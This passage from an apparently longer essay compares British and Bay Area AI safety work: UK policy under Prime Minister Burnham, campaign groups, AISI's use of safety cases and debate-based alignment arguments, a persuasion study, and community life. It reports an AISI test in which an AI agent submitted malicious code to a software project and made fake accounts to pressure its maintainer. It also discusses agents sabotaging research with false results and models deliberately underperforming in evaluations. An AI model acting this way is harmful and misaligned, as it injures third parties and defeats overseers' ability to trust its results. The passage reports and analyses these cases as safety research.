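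It is harder to trace a British policy back to a research paper. The best candidate is probably *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which proposed that governments learn to measure for themselves what AI systems can do. Two years later Britain set up AISI, which does much of what the paper proposed. But ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and the heads of the leading AI companies had visited Downing Street to talk about the risks, so the government might have done the same without the paper. The paper was also only partly British, since Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, wrote it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked in San Francisco.

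The path from expert advice to policy is much clearer in a case from November 2026. On 29 November AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI's staff told Burnham that companies were now using AI to build their next models. They stressed their uncertainty, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham then announced four principles for keeping humans in control, and said that his intervention had come partly from the institute.

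The letter gave Burnham authority and some good wording for a change he was already preparing. The change had other origins too. Burnham told the committee that he had also spoken to the leading companies, some of which wanted governments to intervene, and to other national leaders. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned him, chairs a committee that had published similar principles a fortnight earlier.

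Officials may have changed what researchers study, but the letter also shows influence in the other direction, which the usual story about Whitehall leaves out. An idea that Californian bloggers had kept in discussion appeared in a Downing Street press release. The letter warned mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion under the name that Yudkowsky was using on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

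### GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

GovAI started in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, and Dafoe left for DeepMind. Its researchers publish long papers on subjects such as regulating the most advanced models, and it trains newcomers through short fellowships. GovAI was never purely British. Anderljung, for instance, has also held a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

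A meeting that GovAI held with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, illustrates how its research reaches people outside the field. According to the group's *The UK's position in the international AI landscape*, two fellows had spent a summer studying Britain's place in the world of AI. One of them, Vidya Ramesh, studied how the government could tell other countries and companies what sort of partnerships it wanted. The two organisations presented the research to an audience that included the Alan Turing Institute, the think tank Demos and the American Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who could discuss it without taking a view on the moral importance of future people.

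The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank founded in 2020, writes more directly for officials. In one guide, it advised the government to state where it would never allow autonomous AI agents, such as in the power supply or the nuclear deterrent, and to consider licensing, registration and liability as ways to hold developers responsible. An official could readily turn most of this into a work plan. The guide contains very little argument about whether the risk is real, because its intended readers already accept that it might be.

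Whittlestone became the centre's head of AI policy. She studied mathematics and philosophy, took a doctorate in behavioural science, and worked at both of Cambridge's centres before moving to London. When TIME profiled her in 2023, she was spending much of her time advising British officials on technical details before that autumn's AI summit. She wanted the summit to produce real accountability, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". She had also taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese researchers.

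Her opinions then differed from the ones usually associated with Berkeley. She had spent most of her career on extreme risks, yet she worried that British policy now gave them too much attention compared with inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. She urged officials to consult specialists in AI ethics. She can't have learned this view from working near a government that has to deal with all these problems at once, because she had already co-written a paper at Cambridge against dividing AI's risks into near-term and long-term ones. She was also already part of the movement, having written the introduction to the long-term future on effective altruism's main website in 2017.

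### What is distinctive in British policy

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman of GovAI (2025), describes Britain as less cautious than the European Union and more willing than the United States to address risks from AI. For years ministers asked existing regulators to control how AI was used, for instance in banks and hospitals, but did not regulate its development. After ChatGPT's release they set up AISI and held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Unlike the EU, they put no legal duties on the companies developing the most advanced models.

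The history in this chapter is evidence against the idea that closeness to government formed British AI safety. By 2012 Oxford and Cambridge both had their institutes, about an hour from Westminster by train. Yet in 2016 a Commons committee on AI worried mainly about bias. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and called the real risks more mundane. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed at the time. His government's 2021 AI strategy dealt mostly with the same worries as the Lords, and proposed some work on catastrophic risks in a section near the end.

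Ministers took catastrophic risk seriously only after ChatGPT had alarmed people everywhere, so for most of its life the British hub was close to a government that wasn't very interested in it. Most of what the hub has learned from officials dates from 2023 or later, which is a short time in which to form a culture.

Ritchie and colleagues also disagree with the ministers whose policy they describe. They want a flexible regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI, and separate defences against AI tools that could help someone design biological weapons. They admit that Britain has limited influence abroad because it lacks America's hold over AI companies, the EU's market and China's size.

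### Policy under Burnham

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had passed no such law, and a senior minister had just argued against one.

Burnham's promises are mostly international. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his four principles appear as guardrails for that agreement:

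1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
2. developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
3. independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At home he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

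The main legislation is about cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health and water, cover data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the AI minister told Parliament that he would look at using the bill against newer threats, and that he was setting up a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause a major incident (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

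Ministers tabled new provisions on AI soon afterwards, and observers interpreted them differently. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest amendment to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a new clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government was using a bill on another subject to seek much of the power that campaigners want.

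That would be hard to reconcile with what the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds rejected both a new law on frontier AI and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, arguing that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become normal. The two positions are compatible if companies keep cooperating voluntarily.

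Narayan's statements on legislation have been mixed. At Labour's conference in the autumn, he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary power and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies books without permission risks being sued by the copyright holders, but that is not the same as a ban. Narayan added that he wouldn't introduce a bill for the sake of it, but within days Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

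In that speech he compared AI with the cotton mills of the 1830s. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the factories, he said, but the laws achieved little until the state employed inspectors, four of them at first. The comparison explains why ministers are proud of AISI and in no hurry to regulate. It also weakens their case, because the factory inspectors, unlike AISI, had laws to enforce.

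In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a dangerous one. Parliament's human rights committee had asked for a comprehensive AI bill two months earlier, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

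The international plan has problems too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. In the newest assessment, from the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski points out that the plan also needs both America and China. Reynolds's position is therefore more fragile than it sounds, because he argues that no country can regulate AI alone, which leaves the government's policy dependent on an agreement Britain can't deliver by itself.

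### The campaigners

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, thinks this is far too timid. Its *Superintelligent AI* compares the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment.

The group persuades members of Parliament, often in private briefings, and then publishes their names. By December 2025 more than a hundred had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham three days later, asking him to support the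 bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. ControlAI published their letter. The government opposed the bill, and backbench bills of this kind very rarely become law without the government's help.

The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. Butler sits in the House of Lords, as do several other well-known signatories, including Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster. Peers never face an election, and many have run government departments. Campaigners in Washington have no equivalent group of retired insiders who still sit in the legislature, so this part of ControlAI's work is distinctively British.

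On whether to prohibit superintelligence, London's campaigners are clearly closer to Yudkowsky in Berkeley than to British ministers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to prevent it. ControlAI wants the same prohibition for the same reason. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) found bills with this aim in both Britain and the United States. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training.

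London's policy researchers mostly stand somewhere in between, and they don't agree with one another. In mid-2025 BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people in think tanks and campaign groups, mainly in Britain. Almost every organisation wanted more work aimed at the public. Most British people worry about AI, but few consider it a priority, so politicians lose little by ignoring it. Interviewees also thought that the field talked too much about extinction, in language that outsiders don't use, and had no appealing account of what it was for.

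They were sharply divided over whether Britain should pass an AI law at all. Some thought that the government's concern about catastrophe was a rare opportunity and that a British law would influence other countries. Others expected it to have no effect on the United States, and feared that it would lead AISI to lose its privileged access to American models. Reynolds made the same argument on television about eighteen months later. It isn't clear who took it from whom, but it is a good example of reasoning specific to Britain, because nobody in Berkeley has to weigh a safety law against the risk that American companies will stop showing their models to the government.

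The interviews give a less flattering picture of how the London groups worked together. They coordinated through group chats, monthly meetings and chance conversations, and one group might pay for an opinion poll that another never heard about. Some undermined each other by asking for incompatible things, which one interviewee thought made it easier for the government to do nothing. This is evidence against the view that Berkeley relies on informal networks and London on institutions.

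### Britain or the capital cities

Much of what seems British about London's governance work is also true of Washington. Washington has its own AI policy researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND and elsewhere, who write short briefs for the same reason London's do. A fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who understand AI in Congress and federal agencies, much as secondments do in London.

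Researchers also move easily between the debates in London and Washington. Cavanaugh, a GovAI summer fellow, and Singer, a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, wrote *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) together. They advise Burnham to support chip companies and scientific AI, partly because these give Britain something to offer America and China in return for access to advanced models. A reader couldn't tell from the argument which author worked for which organisation.

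The Bay Area community also works on governance, which complicates the contrast with London. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco co-sponsored a California AI bill, which the governor vetoed. In 2025 the state passed a less strict law, SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Britain has not legislated on frontier AI.

London's remaining distinctive feature is the position of the country whose government its researchers advise. Ritchie and colleagues describe an American debate about national security and competition, in which officials could restrict the sale of technology to Chinese companies. While a researcher in Washington can ask how her government should use that sort of power, one in London has to ask how a government that controls neither the leading companies nor most of their chips can still have influence. This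 affects which problems people choose and explains the interest in summits, shared standards and model access. But a researcher in Ottawa or Seoul would face much the same question, and might well give the same answer.

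## The AI Security Institute and its way of working

Since 2023, the British government has employed scientists at the AI Security Institute to test what the leading AI companies build. If there is a British way of doing technical safety research, the institute is the most likely place to find it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023 from a taskforce with £100 million to spend. It lists more than 100 technical staff, alongside people from Downing Street and the intelligence services. In a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI. Its funding will probably grow, since part of the £500 million in this autumn's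 Budget is for testing frontier models.

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He wanted it to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks to security, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, the defence and aerospace industry's trade association. The timing suggests a diplomatic reason too. Days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the United States also removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name. AISI continued to study loss of control, so the change seems to have affected its image more than its research.

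### Where safety cases come from

AISI's most distinctive method is the safety case, which British industry used for decades before anyone applied it to advanced AI.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal disc. That evening a second pump failed. The night shift started the first pump because they didn't know its valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform less than a month before and found little wrong.

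Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator be required to explain in writing why its platform was safe, and that no platform operate until a regulator had accepted its explanation. Regulations made this law in 1992. Nuclear operators already worked in a similar way, under a licensing system that followed the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. In both industries, an operator that can't show its plant is safe can't run it, even if no inspector has found a fault.

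A safety case starts with a claim, gives an argument for it, and supports each step of the argument with evidence. Suppose the claim is that everyone on a platform would survive a fire. The argument might be that the shelter can resist fire for two hours and that helicopters will arrive within one. The evidence would be furnace tests on the walls and records of rescue drills. Anyone who doubts the case can then object to a particular part of it, perhaps because the drills took place in calm weather or because the argument ignores smoke. (Smoke killed most of the victims of Piper Alpha, many of them in the accommodation block where they were waiting for rescue.)

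The method can also fail badly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is.

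### Two arguments about AI

One of AISI's first templates was for arguing that a model can't do serious damage by hacking. The developer lists the ways the model might cause harm, such as helping an amateur break into an electricity company. For each one, testers choose tasks easier than the real attack. If the model fails them, even after experts have tried hard to get its best performance, the developer can argue that it would fail at the attack as well.

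There are several ways to challenge this. The developer may have overlooked a kind of attack, or the tests may be harder than the real thing in some respect. The model may also have done worse than it could because the testers lacked skill or it deliberately held back. Safety engineers call such objections defeaters, and a good safety case has to answer each one.

Even a sound argument of this kind stops working when models improve. Nobody can argue, for example, that OpenAI's Astra is safe because it is bad at hacking, since OpenAI, which released the model in September 2026, classified its hacking ability as "critical" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

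The developer of a model like that has to argue that it won't cause harm even though it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which AISI's Geoffrey Irving wrote with three colleagues, attempts such an argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent may know so much more than its supervisors that they can't check its results themselves.

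The proposed solution is to train the agent through debates. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's false statements. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally clever opponent, so that even a judge who knows less than both of them can pick the right winner. The safety case then depends on four claims:

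1. the agent has become good at the debate game;
2. an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest;
3. it won't become much less honest once it is at work;
4. the work can tolerate some errors.

Training results can support the first claim, but only if the agent has explored enough strategies during training and isn't concealing a better one. The second is harder to establish, because a dishonest debater might build an argument with thousands of steps, one of which contains an error that its opponent can't find in time. The developer would support the third by continuing to train the agent after deployment, so that it stays honest as the work changes.

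The fourth claim is necessary because training can't make an agent perfectly honest. If an agent answers honestly 99.9 per cent of the time, about ten of every 10,000 results it produces will be false. That may be acceptable if the errors are scattered across many small experiments and people repeat the important ones, but not if a single false result could persuade the company to release a dangerous model.

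Irving and his co-authors concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". But the exercise gave them a list of open questions, which became the basis of the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. A researcher who works this way chooses problems by finding gaps in an argument. Ranking problems by what is at stake, as Bostrom does, would lead her to work on alignment, but she couldn't use it to choose a specific experiment.

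The debate idea came from California, where Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei when all three worked at OpenAI in San Francisco. AISI presented their proposal in a form British engineers would recognise, using a notation for claims, arguments and evidence that the London consultancy Adelard had developed for older industries.

The same attitude to the burden of proof appears in the letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The passages that Burnham and the newspapers quoted express great uncertainty but give no probability. Jones reported that in September Evan Hubinger, who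 leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The directors and Hubinger seem to follow different standards of argument, but the difference may arise only because the directors were writing to a prime minister and Hubinger was posting on X.

### How safety cases reached AI safety

In August 2020, the people who knew how to write safety cases had little to do with the people who worried about superintelligence, though both groups called their subject AI safety. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked on a safety-engineering programme at York and was about to start a doctorate in London, described them in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). The safety engineers worked on machines that existed or nearly did, such as autonomous vehicles and factory robots. They set safety requirements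 for each machine and collected evidence that it met them. The other group, whom Ward called longtermists, studied how to give the right goals to an AI smarter than people. He thought the engineers would benefit from understanding the problems of more general AI, and that their methods might help solve those problems.

Both groups had members in Britain and the United States. Ward's engineers included people at York, at Johns Hopkins University and in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He placed the longtermists at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at OpenAI, CHAI and MIRI in California. An alignment researcher in Oxford in 2020 probably had more in common with one in Berkeley than with a safety engineer in York.

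*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, was an early paper that brought safety cases into the longtermists' debates. It appeared in March 2024, and most of its authors were American. It proposed that developers of advanced AI should have to make a safety case for their systems, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: that the system was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards around it would prevent one, that it was trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers had judged it safe. Krueger was then teaching at Cambridge. Clymer was in the United States and later joined Redwood Research in Berkeley, and Larsen had founded an advocacy group in Washington.

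According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AISI's researchers built their templates directly on the parts of the scheme by Clymer and his co-authors. People in both countries therefore helped bring a British industrial idea into AI safety, and AISI took some of it from a largely American paper. In California, Anthropic soon took up the idea too, publishing three sketches of its own in November 2024.

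The same 2026 paper finds that AISI and its fellow alignment researchers have borrowed the name and general idea of the safety case without much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case while designing a system and revise it for as long as the system is in use. For example, writing down how a platform might catch fire is supposed to change where they put the pipes. Alignment researchers have mostly written arguments to justify models that companies have already built. The critics think this approach rarely takes enough account of how work on a safety case can reduce hazards from the start.

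AISI also lacks an offshore regulator's power to refuse a safety case, and this difference matters more for it as an institution. Cullen's reform combined the written safety case with the power to reject it, so a platform stays shut if the regulator refuses its case. AI companies in Britain can choose whether to write a safety case. AISI can publish a template and read what a company sends, but it can't stop the company from releasing the model.

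Safety cases are also less central to AISI than they were. AISI started a safety case team soon after Irving arrived in April 2024, and later split it into several teams because different risks needed different kinds of work. When developers agree about a threat and have built defences, as with attempts to get help in making biological weapons, AISI can attack the defences and report what gets through. For dangers that may or may not appear, AISI has fewer defences to attack, and researchers disagree about what to look for.

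### Persuasion and an accident

AISI also does research that has little in common with the usual work of Berkeley's safety organisations. One example is its study of political persuasion, led by Kobi Hackenburg, which *Science* published in December 2025.

Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a conversation with one of 19 language models, which tried to change the person's mind about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 factual claims the models had made.

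The researchers studied what makes an AI system persuasive. Personalising the messages made little difference, although many people fear that a model will study each voter and find the words that work on them. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models used many facts and figures, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

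Most Berkeley safety experiments test AI systems, while these used ordinary people as subjects. The random assignment, control groups and very large samples come from political science and psychology. Christopher Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who criticised the field's evidence about scheming, co-wrote the work, which shows the concern with measurement that he and other British academics have brought to the subject. But researchers from MIT and Stanford also co-wrote the *Science* paper. The difference may be between social scientists and computer scientists, and AISI employs more social scientists than a typical alignment non-profit does.

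AISI's hacking tests are closer to what its American counterparts do, and in July 2026 one of them went wrong. AISI had given AI agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 then submitted malicious code to somebody's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. AISI published an incident report and paused its most dangerous hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened control of internet access, arranged to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It was then able to resume most of its testing.

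Three weeks later AISI published a second investigation, into how alignment failures had contributed to the incident. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute's researchers accept that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But they also want to know why models take actions that nobody intended, because people increasingly leave AI systems to do long tasks unsupervised. Anthropic did its own analysis of the same events.

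Reporting an accident in public, with its causes and remedies, is normal in the industries from which AISI borrowed the safety case. That borrowing also makes the accident embarrassing, because writing a safety case for the test would have meant justifying the agents' internet access before anyone switched them on.

### Irving's account

Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons. He thought that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought that very few senior researchers were doing technical work for policy-makers. A more personal reason, he admitted, was his daily discomfort that safety research inside a company can also speed up AI progress, though he thought the benefits often outweighed the risk.

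When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do there if others were already doing the testing. Someone replied, "What do you think?" and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

In 2026, as he prepared to leave for family reasons and start an alignment non-profit in the Bay Area, Irving published *Reflections on AISI*. He wrote that he had misjudged the job, expecting to give up technical safety research and advise on policy. He had believed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside companies, which have the best models and the most computing power. He now called this "a bad take". He accepted that some research needs those resources, but argued that people inside companies come to see the research that companies do best as the research that matters most. Because of this, and some groupthink and shared taste, their safety teams tend to choose from "a fairly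 narrow space of available strategies". He thought independent researchers might find a strategy outside that space that works.

Irving is criticising companies, and California only indirectly. His time at DeepMind in London helped form the opinion he now rejects, and he expects to do his independent research in the Bay Area. He was also recruiting for AISI and about to found an independent organisation, so he had reasons to praise both. Still, his view that the employer causes the narrowness is worth taking seriously, because few people have led research in an American company, a London company and a government.

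In government, he enjoyed meetings where machine-learning researchers sat with civil servants and lawyers to work out what the state should do. In his first days he advised on the wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the start, about 80 per cent of his technical advisory work was on safety cases and the rest was on broader questions. By the end, 80 per cent was broad advice across AISI's teams and 20 per cent was on alignment.

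Irving's case is a small piece of evidence about whether newcomers adopt local habits. Working in government clearly changed how he spent his days, but it didn't replace his ideas about alignment, since the debate method he had helped invent in San Francisco was still at the centre of his research in London.

### What AISI needs from America

The Treasury funds AISI, so its salaries would be unaffected if the field lost every American grant. This funding makes it more independent than most of the British hub.

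Its staff are harder to classify. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, and Irving had worked at OpenAI, and Summerfield had worked at DeepMind as well as Oxford. But de Zoete had advised Sunak in Downing Street, and Adam Beaumont, the interim director before de Zoete and Burnikell took over, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ. Few managers at Berkeley non-profits have worked for an intelligence agency.

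In May 2024 the government announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco, to recruit people there and work more closely with the companies. The British state was setting up a branch in California, which reverses the usual picture of British AI safety as a Californian outpost. The government also implicitly conceded that many of the people AISI wanted to hire, and most of the companies whose models it wanted to test, were there.

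Some of AISI's influence runs from Britain to America. Its software for running tests on AI models, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several other countries' safety institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. They also count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes, often with British help. If researchers in Berkeley test models with software from London, they adopt some of AISI's ideas about what a test should look like. (An American, J. J. Allaire, led the development of Inspect.)

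AISI depends on America most heavily for access to models. No law requires companies to provide that access, and in September 2026 it became clear how fragile the arrangement was. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before its launch on 1 September. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Only American organisations received the model at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to others. Jones reported that AISI did test OpenAI's Astra at about the same time.

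The problem spread later that month, when the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, and that American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble at home, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not give AISI a right to see the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, and warn that AISI can no longer take its privileges for granted.

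This episode weakens one of the arguments against a British AI law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, and some of London's policy researchers fear that legislation would make American companies keep their best models away from Britain. But AISI lost access in September even though Britain had passed no such law. The American government made the decision that mattered, and good relations with the companies can't protect AISI from such decisions.

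If AISI permanently lost early access, its researchers could still study persuasion, write safety cases and test any model that a company sells to the public. They could also examine open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a trained system runs on. But AISI has found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI had to rely on open-weight models, it would be warning ministers about abilities that attackers with access to the best models had already had for months.

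## Community life in Berkeley, London and Oxford

AISI owes many of its habits to being part of a government, but people who say that London and Berkeley think differently are often talking about where researchers live, eat lunch and spend their evenings. Many of Berkeley's safety researchers share houses and offices and go to the same parties. Fewer researchers in Britain do, and some people think this leaves them freer to disagree.

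### What friends do to research

Suppose a researcher in Berkeley thinks of a new way to detect when a model is lying. At dinner, a housemate tells her that someone in his office tried it in March and gave up, so she drops the idea that night. A researcher in London with the same idea may spend two months on it, because the person who gave up never wrote anything down. Usually she has wasted her time, but if the first attempt failed for a bad reason, she may find something the Berkeley researcher missed.

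Friends also help people find work. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, about one respondent in eight had got a job or found an employee through the community. The site itself owes its revival partly to a friendship. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs it, thinks he probably wouldn't have relaunched it if he hadn't known one of its previous maintainers socially. The maintainer thinks Habryka made up his mind at a New Year's party connected with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation from Oxford. (The maintainer had started the work while living in Texas, so not all of it depended on Berkeley.)

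The same friendships can make people reluctant to voice some opinions. In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of them involved in alignment, and chatted with about thirty. One young researcher avoided asking questions that might sound stupid, because he had come to find mentors and was afraid they would dismiss him. Another had doubts about Google's investment in Anthropic but kept them from his friends there, partly because he might apply for a job at the company. Both had softened their views by the time the interviews appeared.

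Someone else liked to talk about consciousness and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He got odd looks at parties and became more reserved. In Oxford he would have found many people who shared his interests, since Parfit spent much of his later career defending moral realism.

The interviewer picked some of these stories because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to how common such experiences are. One reader replied with a more direct comparison, reporting that at nearly every social event they attended in the Bay Area, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office. They hadn't experienced this in Boston, Oxford or Washington, even while working full-time in the same field. But they had stayed in the Bay Area for only about six weeks at a time, and always for work.

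### Berkeley's houses and offices

In 2020 an employee of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. At five people per house, that makes 190 residents. The employee guessed that about half the community lived in such houses, which put the total at about 400. That figure was probably too low, because nearly 300 people had bought tickets to the community's winter solstice celebration the year before.

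A newcomer in 2022 could expect to pay $1,600 to $1,800 a month for a room near the centre of Berkeley, or about $1,000 to share one. Two of the effective altruists' houses held monthly dinners open to newcomers. Hosts announced some of the other parties and dinners on a Facebook page and invited guests personally to the rest.

The offices were harder to get into. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran one that about 140 people could use and about 40 did use in a typical week. Redwood Research ran the other, Constellation, which had no application form at the time. Its desks went mainly to staff of established organisations, including MIRI, the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. Researchers at Constellation could therefore have lunch with staff of the field's main funders, whom researchers in London had to contact by email.

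Constellation has since started a visiting fellows programme. FAR Labs, a shared office run by the research non-profit FAR AI, takes applications from short-term visitors and long-term members.

Lightcone closed its office in 2023 and concentrated on Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley for conferences and courses. LessWrong lists Lighthaven's users as including MATS, the forecasting conference Manifest, and LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers. One guest described Lighthaven as an excellent house-party venue crossed with Disneyland. Some of the events there are open to anyone. *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday*, a June 2026 invitation on the popular rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, told readers that they didn't need to know anything about the blog to attend, and that Berkeley's meetup was usually the biggest of the season.

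Some visitors enjoy Lighthaven so much that they move to Berkeley. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (2025), by someone who helps to run events there, warns them that many of the people they met will have flown home to Seattle or New York. A Berkeley resident commented that the city is "uniquely weird because of how professionalized it is". Another, who had moved from New York and loved Berkeley, had heard of people without a job in the field taking years to find friends. In Berkeley, then, people may enter the social life through a job as often as the reverse.

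### A visitor to London

In August 2023 a visitor to London wrote on LessWrong that the city had surprisingly little rationalist community, even though enough people there read the site. The effective altruists seemed active, but the rationalist meetups had a different atmosphere. The visitor found it harder than in the Bay Area to get invited to something interesting every week just by turning up.

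The visitor suggested three explanations without choosing between them. Berkeley might have benefited from a head start. It might also have benefited from Lightcone, since Britain had plenty of EA organisations but no similar rationalist one. Or British people might be less weird, or differ in some other way that made a community like Berkeley's harder to build. Only the last explanation has much to do with national culture, since a few years and a well-run venue could remove the other two differences.

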